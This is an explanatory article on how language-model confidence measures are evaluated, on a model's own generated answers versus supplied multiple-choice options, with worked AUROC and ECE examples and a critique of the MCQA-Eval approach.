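# Testing a language model's confidence on supplied answers or on its own

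## How a confidence score is tested, with and without generation

A confidence score is a number that goes with a language model's answer and should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Developers use such scores to decide when a model should decline to answer, or when to hand a question to a larger model. To test a score, researchers collect answers, establish which ones are correct, and check whether those got higher scores. The model under test can generate the answers itself, or the evaluator can supply them for the model to score, usually from the options of a multiple-choice benchmark.

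*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates testing on supplied answers with the question "Climate is generally described in terms of what?" The question comes from QASC, a benchmark of eight-option commonsense questions. The right option is "local weather conditions", and "sand" is a distractor, a wrong option written for the question.

| | Test on own answers | Test on supplied answers |
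|---|---|---|
| What the model gets | The question | The question with an option in the answer's place, once for each of the eight |
| What receives a score | Whatever the model writes, say "temperature and rainfall" | "Sand", "local weather conditions" and the other six options |
| Where the correctness label comes from | A person or a second model compares the reply with a reference answer | The benchmark's answer key |

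The evaluator checks the confidence score against a correctness label, which marks the answer right or wrong. When the model writes its own answer, such as "Temperature and rainfall", it may be worded differently from the answer key, so someone has to decide whether the two mean the same thing. Often another language model decides, a procedure known as answer matching. When the answers are supplied, the labels come with the benchmark, but the model might never have written any of the eight options itself.

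### From token probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question x and on the tokens before it:

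P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose "local" has probability 0.2 after the climate question, "weather" has 0.5 after "local", and "conditions" has 0.6 after "local weather". The string "local weather conditions" then has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06. An evaluator can get this figure without having the model write anything. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which the evaluator puts the string after the prompt, runs the model once over the whole text, reads the log probability of each of the string's tokens at its position, and adds them up. The arithmetic is the same whether the model or a benchmark's author wrote the string.

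To generate text, a program uses the same probabilities to pick one token, appends it, runs the model again, and repeats until it picks an end marker. Under sampling, it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about 6 replies in 100 would begin "local weather conditions". The program can divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If "the" were the most probable first token, with probability 0.3, greedy decoding would open with "the" and never produce the exact string "local weather conditions", even though that string has a probability of 6%. Biderman and colleagues point out that an evaluator can tell from the same single run whether greedy decoding would reproduce a supplied string, by checking whether each of its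 tokens ranks first at its position.

### Ways of measuring confidence

A confidence measure is a rule C(x, y) that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. The *token score* is computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Simply multiplying these probabilities penalises long answers. A one-token answer with probability 0.08 scores higher than "local weather conditions" at 0.06, even though the three tokens of the longer answer have a geometric mean probability of about 0.39 (the cube root of 0.06). Many evaluators therefore average over tokens or divide the log probability by the answer's length in bytes. The *scoring context* is the text before the answer when the evaluator computes the token score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares three scoring contexts: one bare, one ending in "Answer:" and one ending in "Guess:".

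Current work computes token scores on both generated and supplied answers. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) averages the token probabilities of the model's generated responses, while *JET* (2026) reads the probabilities of supplied candidates without sampling. Both need the model's logits, which many commercial models do not expose. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of mathematical accuracy, therefore ranks options by log-likelihood for open-weight models and has closed models write their answers.

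*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model expresses in words or as a written number, such as "80%". *CALIBER* (2026) stresses that it matters when the model writes the number, because before reasoning the model can base it only on the question, and afterwards it can use the reasoning too. To test a supplied answer, the evaluator has to put it in the prompt and ask the model for a number. Rating that answer is a somewhat different task from rating a reply the model has just written.

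*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced *P(True)*. The prompt shows the question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "True" as its next token. Implementations differ slightly. For instance, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, with and without a capital or a leading space.

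Consistency measures count how many of several sampled replies agree with the answer in question. They also work on supplied answers, in which case the evaluator doesn't need to do any grading but still has to generate the comparison replies.

### AUROC and ECE on five answers

Suppose five answers have confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and that the first, second and fourth are right.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

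ECE, expected calibration error, asks whether the numbers can be taken at face value. The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages these distances weighted by group size. With one group above 0.5 and one below:

- the upper group has average confidence 0.8 and accuracy 2/3, a distance of 0.133;
- the lower group has average confidence 0.3 and accuracy 1/2, a distance of 0.2;
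- ECE is 3/5 × 0.133 + 2/5 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The choice of groups affects ECE, particularly in small samples. With ten equal-width groups, a common default, each of the five answers would be in its own group and ECE would be 0.36. Kadavath and colleagues also use ten groups but put an equal number of predictions in each.

The same scores can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If all five answers get a confidence of 0.6, which is their overall accuracy, ECE falls to zero but AUROC drops to 0.5 because every pair is tied. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to explain why it reports both. Halving the original five scores keeps their order, so AUROC stays at 0.83, but all of them now fall in the lower group and ECE rises to 0.3. Because AUROC depends only on order, it suits token scores better. A model that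 is sure of a fact but could phrase it in ten equally likely ways gives each phrasing a probability of 0.1, which doesn't mean the answer has a 10% chance of being right.

### The same metric over two sources of answers

Let ρ be the distribution of questions, π(y | x) the probability that the model answers question x with y, and q(y | x) the probability that an outside source supplies y. Let Z(x, y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a metric M such as AUROC or ECE, the two targets are:

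- own answers: M of C against Z, with x drawn from ρ and y from π(y | x);
- supplied answers: M of C against Z, with x drawn from ρ and y from q(y | x).

Both tests use the same questions, confidence measure and definition of a right answer, and differ only in the source of the answer y. For QASC, q gives each of the eight options probability 1/8, regardless of what the model would have written.

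Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws the same distinction for audits of a model's alignment and bounds the difference. If the loss on each answer lies between 0 and L, its averages over the two sources differ by at most 2L times their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities the two sources give any set of question–answer pairs. Because the loss is never negative, a tighter bound of L times the distance also holds. The bound covers the Brier score, the average of (C − Z)², with L = 1 for confidences between 0 and 1. It does not carry over directly to AUROC, which compares pairs of answers, or to ECE, which groups answers before comparing their average confidence with their accuracy.

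Even for the Brier score, the bound can be almost uninformative. Suppose that a model's exact reply is one of the eight option strings only 5% of the time. The distance is then at least 0.95, so a score that runs from 0 to 1 could differ by almost its whole range. The actual difference could be much smaller, or zero, so whether the results diverge for a particular model and measure has to be tested.

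The two tests can be expected to give different ECEs, because ECE can be zero only if average confidence equals overall accuracy. Over all eight options of every QASC question, accuracy is 12.5%, since one option in eight is right. Over the model's own answers, it is whatever the model achieves, perhaps 80%. A confidence measure can therefore be well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on the other just because the share of right answers differs. AUROC does not depend directly on that share, only on how the scores are distributed among right answers and among wrong ones.

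### Where the two tests came from

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran both kinds of test on models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, which are small and old by present standards. They began with multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompt listed the options with letters, and they took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, and calibration generally improved with size. The researchers thought it crucial that the model saw the options first. Without that, they did not expect calibrated probabilities, because the probability of one answer would be split between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

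A model can do well on multiple-choice questions by comparing the listed options, without judging any of them individually. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse. So they turned to P(True), testing it first on supplied answers, using the right option and one randomly chosen wrong option for each question. The 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, though it was overconfident at the extremes.

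Then they had the models answer questions in trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks, and asked for P(True) on those samples. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. It improved with examples, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than the models' answers in general. The researchers suspected that a model's own samples are harder to judge because they may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. They found that models of every size could more easily sort smaller models' samples into right and wrong. They worked mostly with models fresh from pretraining. One model they had further trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated on multiple choice until they raised the temperature to 2.5, so the 2022 calibration results may not apply to today's assistants.

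### Two things called "generation-free"

The 2022 work also included P(IK), for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. To train it on trivia, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and graded each one. P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a passage-completion task.

Later measures of this kind take less work to set up. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Their refinement, Internal Confidence, which they call "generation-free", averages that probability over the model's layers and the last tokens of the prompt. For Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the averaging made almost no difference to AUROC on trivia (0.647, against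 0.649 for the plain version). Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the model's internal activations at the last token of the question, separately for questions it went on to get right and those it got wrong. They score a new question by its position along the line between the two averages. A line fitted on trivia also worked on questions about cities and birth years, and about 160 examples were enough for robust results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did little better than chance.

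Both groups had to generate and grade answers to test these measures. The score predicts whether the model itself will answer correctly, which a benchmark's answer key doesn't show. Chen and colleagues count a question as within the model's knowledge if greedy decoding gives the right answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also generate answers at temperature zero and compare them with the reference answers. They avoid multiple-choice questions because a model can get those right by luck.

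An evaluation is generation-free in another sense when all the answers it scores are supplied. Such an evaluation cannot test a measure computed from the question alone, because the measure gives the same score to all eight options of a QASC question. The right options therefore have the same distribution of scores as the wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.5 however well the measure predicts which questions the model will get right.

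## The case for testing on supplied answers

Supplied answers are attractive mainly because they come already labelled. In *MCQA-Eval*, a preprint posted in February 2025, Liu and colleagues make the fullest case for using them. They argue that the labels people put on a model's own answers are often too poor to show which of two confidence measures is better. If so, it may be worth giving up the model's own answers to get good labels.

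### How grading can change the ranking

The objection to testing a model on its own answers concerns the correctness function, the person or program that labels those answers right or wrong. People grade most reliably, but they are too slow and expensive for large datasets. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU miss correct answers that use different words. Language-model judges handle paraphrase better, but Liu and colleagues cite studies in which automatic grading was only about 85% accurate. They also cite studies in which judges favoured long answers or answers from models like themselves.

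Many of these graders return a similarity score between 0 and 1, so the evaluator must choose a threshold above which an answer counts as right. Liu and colleagues re-examined results from *Generating with Confidence* (Lin et al., 2024) on Llama 2 13B's answers to CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. The original threshold, chosen by hand, was 0.7. When Liu and colleagues changed only the threshold, one consistency measure could rank at either the top or the bottom.

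Judges also disagree with each other, and the same judge can give the same reply different scores. Liu and colleagues had a GPT judge grade the reply "Temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation" to the climate question, with "local weather conditions" as the reference. It scored the reply 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7 over three runs, so with a threshold of 0.5 the reply would be marked wrong twice and right once. Another question was about a passage in which a speaker says it would be madness to accuse a king's favourite without proof. The model was asked why the ruler would not believe the accusers and replied "They have no proof", while the reference said that the accused was the king's favourite. Two Llama judges scored the reply 0 and a GPT judge scored it 0.8, and a human grader could defend either verdict.

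To see what such noise does to a ranking, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the correctness scores:

f̃ = sigmoid(logit(f) + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here f is the original score, logit(f) is ln(f / (1 − f)), and the sigmoid function is the inverse of the logit. The noise mostly affects borderline answers. With σ = 1, an answer scored 0.6 falls below 0.5 about 34% of the time, and one scored 0.9 does so only 1.4% of the time. In the ranking of six consistency measures, the third and fourth swapped places, as did the fifth and sixth, while the top two stayed in place. Liu and colleagues call this "significant instability", which seems strong for two swaps between neighbours. They also note that their noise is unbiased, whereas a real judge may make systematic errors that favour some measures over others.

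Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show why that difference matters. Suppose a grader flips each label with probability p, regardless of the answer, and that right and wrong answers are equally common. In a large sample, the measured AUROC is then

AUROC (noisy) = (1 − 2p) × AUROC + p

If p is 0.1, a measure with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. This holds for other proportions of right and wrong answers as long as p is below one half, though the constants change. Errors that depend on the answer can change the order. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the correctness function that gave each measure its best result, the measure based on an answer's least probable token was among the top three 50% of the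 time. Under their reference grading, which averaged several judges, the figure was 12.5%. This is better evidence for the complaint than the simulation in *MCQA-Eval*.

### Scoring an option the model did not write

*MCQA-Eval*'s remedy is to treat each option of a multiple-choice question as if the model had written it. The evaluator removes the list of options and turns the item into an open question. The QASC prompt includes an instruction to "provide a concise answer to the following question in a short phrase", then the climate question, and ends with "Answer: sand". The evaluator records the token score for "sand", then repeats this for the other seven options. For P(True), the evaluator inserts the option as the proposed answer.

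Consistency measures need some real answers to compare the option with. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 20 answers to the open question in the ordinary way.
2. Compute the similarity between every two of them.
3. Add one option, compute its similarity to each sample, and derive its confidence from the enlarged table.
4. Take the option out and put in the next one, keeping the same 20 samples.

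Suppose there are only three samples, "weather conditions", "average weather" and "temperature and rainfall", and similarity is the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Local weather conditions" has similarities of 2/3, 1/4 and 0 to the samples, for a total of 0.92. "Sand" has a total of 0. Some of the measures in the paper use such totals, and others place the answers in a space and score an option by how near it is to the centre. The options are added one at a time, so "sand" and "forests" cannot raise each other's scores. The AUROC calculation excludes the samples because nobody has graded them.

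Testing on supplied answers works only for measures that score a particular answer. Lin et al. distinguish confidence in a particular answer from uncertainty, which is how widely the possible answers to a question are spread. A measure of the spread, like P(IK), gives all of a question's options the same score.

For measures that do score individual answers, using supplied answers has two benefits besides reducing grading work. Every model is tested on the same answers, so a difference between two models cannot come from one of them having written answers that were easier to judge. There are also plenty of wrong answers on which to test a confidence measure. QASC's 926 questions come with 6,482 wrong options, while a model that answers each question once and gets 95% right makes only about 46 mistakes.

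The labels are not quite as clean as the term "gold-standard" suggests, though. An answer key marks the best of the listed options, and without that list for comparison, an option marked wrong may still be a fair answer to the question. For example, one of the paper's sample prompts gives "making music" as an answer to "What do people typically do while playing guitar?" Most people would accept that answer, but it would count as wrong if the question's writer had preferred another option.

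### Does it give the same ranking?

Liu and colleagues tried twelve confidence measures on four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 32B. Six were consistency measures, five were token scores with different weightings, and one was P(True). The questions came from five benchmarks covering commonsense (CommonsenseQA and QASC), medical examinations (MedQA) and English reading comprehension at two levels (RACE-m and RACE-h).

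On QASC they also ran the usual test, in which GPT-4o mini grades the model's own answers, and compared how the two tests rank the six measures. Six measures make 15 pairs, and the table shows how many of them both tests put in the same order.

| Threshold for the judge's score | Consistency measures | Token scores and P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| 0.7 | 8 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
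| 0.9 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

At the 0.9 threshold the agreement is almost complete, with one swap between neighbours among the consistency measures. This is unlikely to be luck, because a random ordering of six measures matches a given one exactly only once in 720 tries. At the other two thresholds, the consistency measures agree on 9 and 8 pairs, close to the average of 7.5 for random orderings. The measure that came first at both 0.5 and 0.7, which relies on whether answers contradict each other, came fourth on supplied answers. Its AUROC there was 0.62, against 0.73 for the leader, so a developer using supplied answers to choose a measure would have chosen a different one.

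So a lot depends on whether 0.9 is the right threshold. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear which threshold gives the most reliable ranking. Choosing 0.9 because it agrees with the supplied-answer test would assume what the comparison was meant to establish. The agreement may also have little to do with reliability. At 0.9, a reply counts as right only if the judge finds it very close to the reference, which is the benchmark's correct option. "Temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation", which scored 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7, would count as wrong every time. The model's own answers that still count as right would then closely resemble the right option in the supplied-answer test, so matching rankings would be less surprising. This is only a guess, and checking it would mean reading the replies that change label between thresholds.

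The comparison also seems to use only one model, since the ranking given for supplied answers matches the full results for Llama 2 7B but for none of the other three. Even for that model, part of the exact match depends on tiny differences. The token scores ranked second, third and fourth had AUROCs of 0.777, 0.776 and 0.775, and with this many questions the sampling error of each is probably a little under 0.01. The errors partly cancel when two measures score the same answers, but a new sample of questions could easily reorder these three. The comparison is therefore evidence only that the two tests can agree for one old model, on one benchmark, under one strict way of grading.

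### How much grading costs, and other ways to avoid it

GPT-4o mini took about two and a half hours to grade 20 replies to each of the 926 questions, or 18,520 replies at roughly two a second. Grading would cost more with a stronger judge, or with a dataset like CoQA, in which every question comes with a passage. But the 20 replies are mainly needed for the consistency measures. Testing a token score on one reply per question takes only 926 grades, which would take under eight minutes at the same rate. Consistency measures need the samples in either test, so using supplied answers saves only the grading.

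An evaluator can also get exact labels while testing the model's own answers. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), three of the four of whom had worked on *MCQA-Eval*, repeat the complaint about thresholds and judges in *Position*. Their first remedy is to test confidence measures on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer by running the code or comparing a final number. They want every measure to pass such a test before anyone applies it to open-ended text. Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks with exact checks. For ordinary questions, they suggest computing the metric separately with several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the variation in their estimates.

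These alternatives weaken the argument from noisy labels. It remains a good argument for factual questions with short answers, because those answers can't be checked by executing them as code and judges still disagree about them. Whether answer matching is now good enough for those questions is a separate issue.

### P(True) on the later models

The ranking of measures on Llama 2 7B predicts their ranking on the other models poorly, mainly because of P(True). On QASC, P(True) came last of the six non-consistency measures with Llama 2 7B but first with each of the other three models. The table gives the AUROC on supplied answers for P(True), then for sequence likelihood, which is the token score without any correction for length.

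| P(True) / sequence likelihood | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-4 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.62 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.82 |
| QASC | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.79 |
| MedQA | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| RACE-m | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.73 |
| RACE-h | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.64 |

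Liu and colleagues note that earlier studies found P(True) much weaker, and suggest that newer models are better at judging answers. That fits most of the table, but it doesn't explain why Qwen2.5, the largest of the four models, scores close to chance on both reading benchmarks while Phi-4 reaches 0.91 and 0.87.

Alternatively, P(True) may be better at rejecting a benchmark's distractors than at catching a model's own mistakes. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested models on their own answers and found that P(True) did not stand out on any type of task. But they used different models and questions, so we can't tell whether the source of the answers made the difference. The QASC comparison can't settle this either, because it used the only model on which P(True) also did badly on supplied answers. Running both tests on Phi-4 or Qwen2.5 would have been far more informative.

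The paper also reports ECE, but Liu and colleagues first recalibrated the scores because some of the measures do not produce numbers between 0 and 1. A low ECE here can be misleading. On MedQA with Llama 2 7B, P(True) has an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of only 0.006. One option in five is right, so giving every option a confidence of about 20% would produce an ECE that low.

### Should a good measure do well on both tests?

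Liu and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why results on supplied answers should matter. The first is that a measure that predicts correctness well should do well on both supplied answers and the model's own. This is true of an ideal measure, because if C(x, y) were the real probability that y is a correct answer to x, for every possible y, it would be well calibrated whoever wrote the answers.

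A good result on supplied answers doesn't imply a good result on the model's own, which is the inference an evaluator needs. Suppose that five of a question's seven distractors are absurd, like "sand", and two are plausible. A measure always ranks the right option above the absurd ones but does no better than chance against the plausible ones. Its AUROC on the supplied answers is (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 7, or about 0.86. If the model itself only writes the right answer or one of the plausible wrong ones, the same measure has an AUROC of 0.5 on the model's own answers, because the easy comparisons are gone.

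A measure can also do badly on supplied answers and still be useful. Liu and colleagues mention probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe trained while the model was generating its own text might do worse on supplied answers. They add that this could count against the probe, since a good measure should generalise. That seems right if the probe will score text from other sources, such as candidate answers from several models. It matters little if the developer only wants to know when to trust one model's replies.

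A measure that does poorly on supplied answers is therefore not a general detector of correct answers. If a measure does well on them, it is worth trying on the model's own answers, though how well it will do there is still unknown.

### Answers the model could write but almost never does

The second reason is that the model could have written any of the options. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so the model has some chance of generating any string of tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that, whatever the string, a robust measure "should be expected to model it well".

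The premise is sound for plain sampling. It means that no sharp line separates the answers a model can give from those it can't, and that an evaluator could in principle reweight supplied answers by how likely the model is to write them. A failure on "sand" is also a fair counterexample to any claim that a measure works on every possible answer.

But a chance above zero can be very small. If an option has three tokens, each with probability 0.001, the model will write it once in a billion replies on average, so a confidence measure could be completely wrong about that option without any user noticing. In the supplied-answer test on QASC, the same option counts for an eighth of the question, as much as the answer the model gives most often. Results carry over from one test to the other only if the measure behaves similarly on the answers that count in each, and the softmax function doesn't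 ensure that.

In practice the chance is often exactly zero, because many systems truncate the distribution before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero. Suppose "sand" has probability 0.001 as the first word of a reply and p is 0.9. If more probable words already add up to 0.9, the system will never start a reply with "sand". Greedy decoding allows only one reply per question. Liu and colleagues account for this by limiting their claim to strings that do not violate the generation settings. With that limit the argument is correct, but it no longer covers every option in a benchmark, and an evaluator would have to check which options a particular system could still produce.

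### What Liu and colleagues do not claim

Liu and colleagues present *MCQA-Eval* as a complement to tests on generated answers, and write that it should not be the only evaluation. They acknowledge that the inserted options may not resemble what the model would have written. They say that anyone evaluating confidence measures for a specific model and the text it generates should not skip the generation step.

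## The case for testing on the model's own answers

Users of a language model see only the answers it gives. If a chatbot marks an answer as 90% certain, the user wants to know how often the answers it marks that way are right. A wrong answer can mislead users only if the model gives it, and one it gives often can mislead many people, whether or not a benchmark lists it. A claim about the model's reliability is therefore a claim about its own answers, as Liu and colleagues accept.

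Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also say that deployment is where overconfident mistakes do real harm. They add that researchers rely on confidence when they use one model to judge another's output. The judge scores text it didn't write, so here the argument from deployment favours testing on supplied answers, as long as they come from the same source as the text it will judge in use.

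This argument from purpose is a reason to test on the model's own answers, but it doesn't show that the two tests will give different results. On some measures the results may be the same, though they can differ a lot even when the same confidence rule applies in both tests.

### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions without seeing any options. A confidence rule scores each answer either 0.9 or 0.3, and the score doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. (Real measures can break this assumption. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports higher confidence in answers presented as the model's own.) Of the model's 60 correct answers, 54 score 0.9 and 6 score 0.3. Of its 40 wrong answers, 30 score 0.9 and 10 score 0.3.

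There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 54 × 10 = 540 of them and ties in 54 × 30 + 6 × 10 = 1,680. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (540 + 840) / 2,400 = 0.575, a little better than guessing. Of the 84 answers given 0.9 confidence, 54 are right, or 64%. Of the 16 given 0.3, 6 are right, or 37.5%. ECE is 0.84 × 0.257 + 0.16 × 0.075 = 0.228.

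Now the evaluator scores the benchmark's options instead, one correct option and three distractors per question. On the 60 questions the model got right, the correct option is the model's own answer, so it again gets 0.9 on 54 questions and 0.3 on 6. On the other 40 questions, the correct option gets 0.3. Of the 300 distractors, 6 get 0.9 and 294 get 0.3. The last column of the table shows a variation with more tempting distractors, discussed below.

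| | Own answers | Supplied answers | Supplied answers, luring distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers at 0.9 and 0.3 | 54 and 6 | 54 and 46 | 54 and 46 |
| Wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.3 | 30 and 10 | 6 and 294 | 240 and 60 |
| AUROC | 0.575 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| ECE | 0.228 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Share right at 0.9 | 64% | 90% | 18% |

On supplied answers the rule looks decent. Answers at 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and the whole ECE of 0.14 comes from the options at 0.3, of which only 46 in 340 are right. A developer might reasonably show users the answers at 0.9 and withhold the rest. Among the 84 of the model's own answers that users would then see, the developer would expect about 8 errors, but there would be 30. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* warns of the reverse problem, that a threshold set on a model's own answers does not carry over to supplied ones.

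The two results differ mainly because most of the model's confident errors were not among the options. Any confident error included as an option would have scored 0.9 again. Only 6 distractors scored 0.9, so at least 24 of the 30 confident errors were missing from the test.

Real models make errors of this kind. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) samples several answers to each question and separates "ghost" errors, which the model repeats, from "flickering" errors, which change from sample to sample. Ghost errors are harder to detect, and which errors are ghosts depends on the model. A benchmark's distractors include a given model's ghost errors only by chance or when the question writer anticipated them.

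### The share of right answers

With only two confidence levels, three numbers determine the results. Let r be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that score 0.9, and b the share of wrong answers that do. Then

AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2

share right at 0.9 = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

For the model's own answers, the base rate r is 0.6, a is 0.9 and b is 0.75. For the supplied answers, r is 0.25, a is 0.54 and b is 0.02. The base rate affects the second formula but not the first.

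Correcting only the base rate makes the estimate worse. The benchmark fixes r at one in four. If the evaluator changes it to 0.6 and leaves a and b alone, the share right at 0.9 rises from a misleading 90% to 98%, even further from the true 64%. The easy distractors inflate this share, and the low base rate had partly offset that effect.

The value of a changes too, because the test includes the correct answers to 40 questions that the model got wrong. The model's users never see those answers. Without them, a would be 0.9 again and AUROC would be 0.94, so including them happens to bring the result closer to the truth. Anyone who sees only the 0.76 can't tell that it combines two large errors in opposite directions.

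ECE can change a lot when accuracy changes and confidence doesn't. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave several models 4,326 short factual questions, first on their own and then with the correct answer and three distractors to choose from. The accuracy of GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, rose from 20.4% to 65.4% with the choices, and its ECE fell from 0.612 to 0.165. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so its average confidence was about 0.82 both times. Choosing from a list is a different task from scoring supplied answers one at a time, so this is only indirect evidence about the two tests.

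Medical researchers face the same difficulty in case-control studies, which recruit sick and healthy people separately. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that such a study can't give the probability that someone with a positive result is ill, because nobody knows the size of the population that the two groups came from. A user of the model needs the same kind of number, the share of answers that are right among those the model gives a confidence of 0.9.

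### Easy distractors and luring ones

The value of b depends on who wrote the wrong answers and how hard they tried to make them plausible. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) turned open-ended benchmarks into multiple-choice ones, at first using answers to other questions as the wrong options. The researchers suspected that a model might reject these as irrelevant without knowing the right answer, so for trivia and school mathematics they also had a Llama 3.1 model write plausible wrong answers. They were measuring accuracy, but irrelevant options can raise a confidence measure's score in the same way.

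In medicine this is called spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that case-control studies tend to compare the sickest patients with the healthiest controls, which makes a test look better than it is. It cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overestimated diagnostic performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population.

Made-up wrong answers can also look different from right ones. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore compares detectors of false statements with a baseline that uses only text similarity. If a detector's AUROC is above 0.85 but within 0.05 of the baseline's, the paper treats the result as a possible artefact of how the benchmark was built. The same check would be useful for confidence measures tested on distractors.

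The bias can also go the other way. A good examiner writes distractors that attract people who don't know the answer, and the confidence rule may give these high scores too. Suppose 240 of the 300 distractors score 0.9. Then b is 0.8 and AUROC falls to 0.37, worse than guessing, although the model's own answers haven't changed. A developer would discard the rule, or even reverse it, even though it still has a little value on the answers that users see.

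The rule can assign high confidence to answers the model doesn't give, because the model gives only one answer per question while the rule can accept several. Here it accepts an average of 2.4 distractors per question. A model can rate an option as convincing when it is supplied but never produce it otherwise, just as a person can be convinced by a suggestion they would not have thought of.

*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, shows that distractors can be this strong. People marked the strongest distractors in advance, and on a set of 346 questions the models gave the true answer a higher probability than these distractors only about a third of the time. That is close to the AUROC of 0.37 in the example, though *Chronologic* compares answers to the same question and AUROC also compares across questions. Language models wrote most of these distractors,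 which may partly explain why they worked so well on other language models.

So writing harder distractors is not a reliable correction. It raises b and lowers AUROC, but the writer should stop when b matches its value for the model's own errors, and finding that value requires the model's own answers.

### Reweighting supplied answers

An evaluator could try to correct the results afterwards by counting each supplied answer in proportion to how often the model would give it. With π for the model's probabilities and q for the test's, as before, the weight is

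w(x, y) = π(y | x) / q(y | x)

If the model gives an answer half the time and the test supplies it a quarter of the time, its weight is 2. "Sand", as an answer to the climate question, has a weight near zero. For any quantity g(x, y) that the evaluator wants to average, such as the squared error of the confidence score, the q in the weight cancels:

Σ q(y | x) × w(x, y) × g(x, y) = Σ π(y | x) × g(x, y)

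The left side is a weighted average over supplied answers, and the right side is the unweighted average over the model's own answers. For AUROC, the evaluator weights each pair by the product of the weights of its two answers. For ECE, the evaluator uses the weights to calculate the size, confidence and accuracy of each group.

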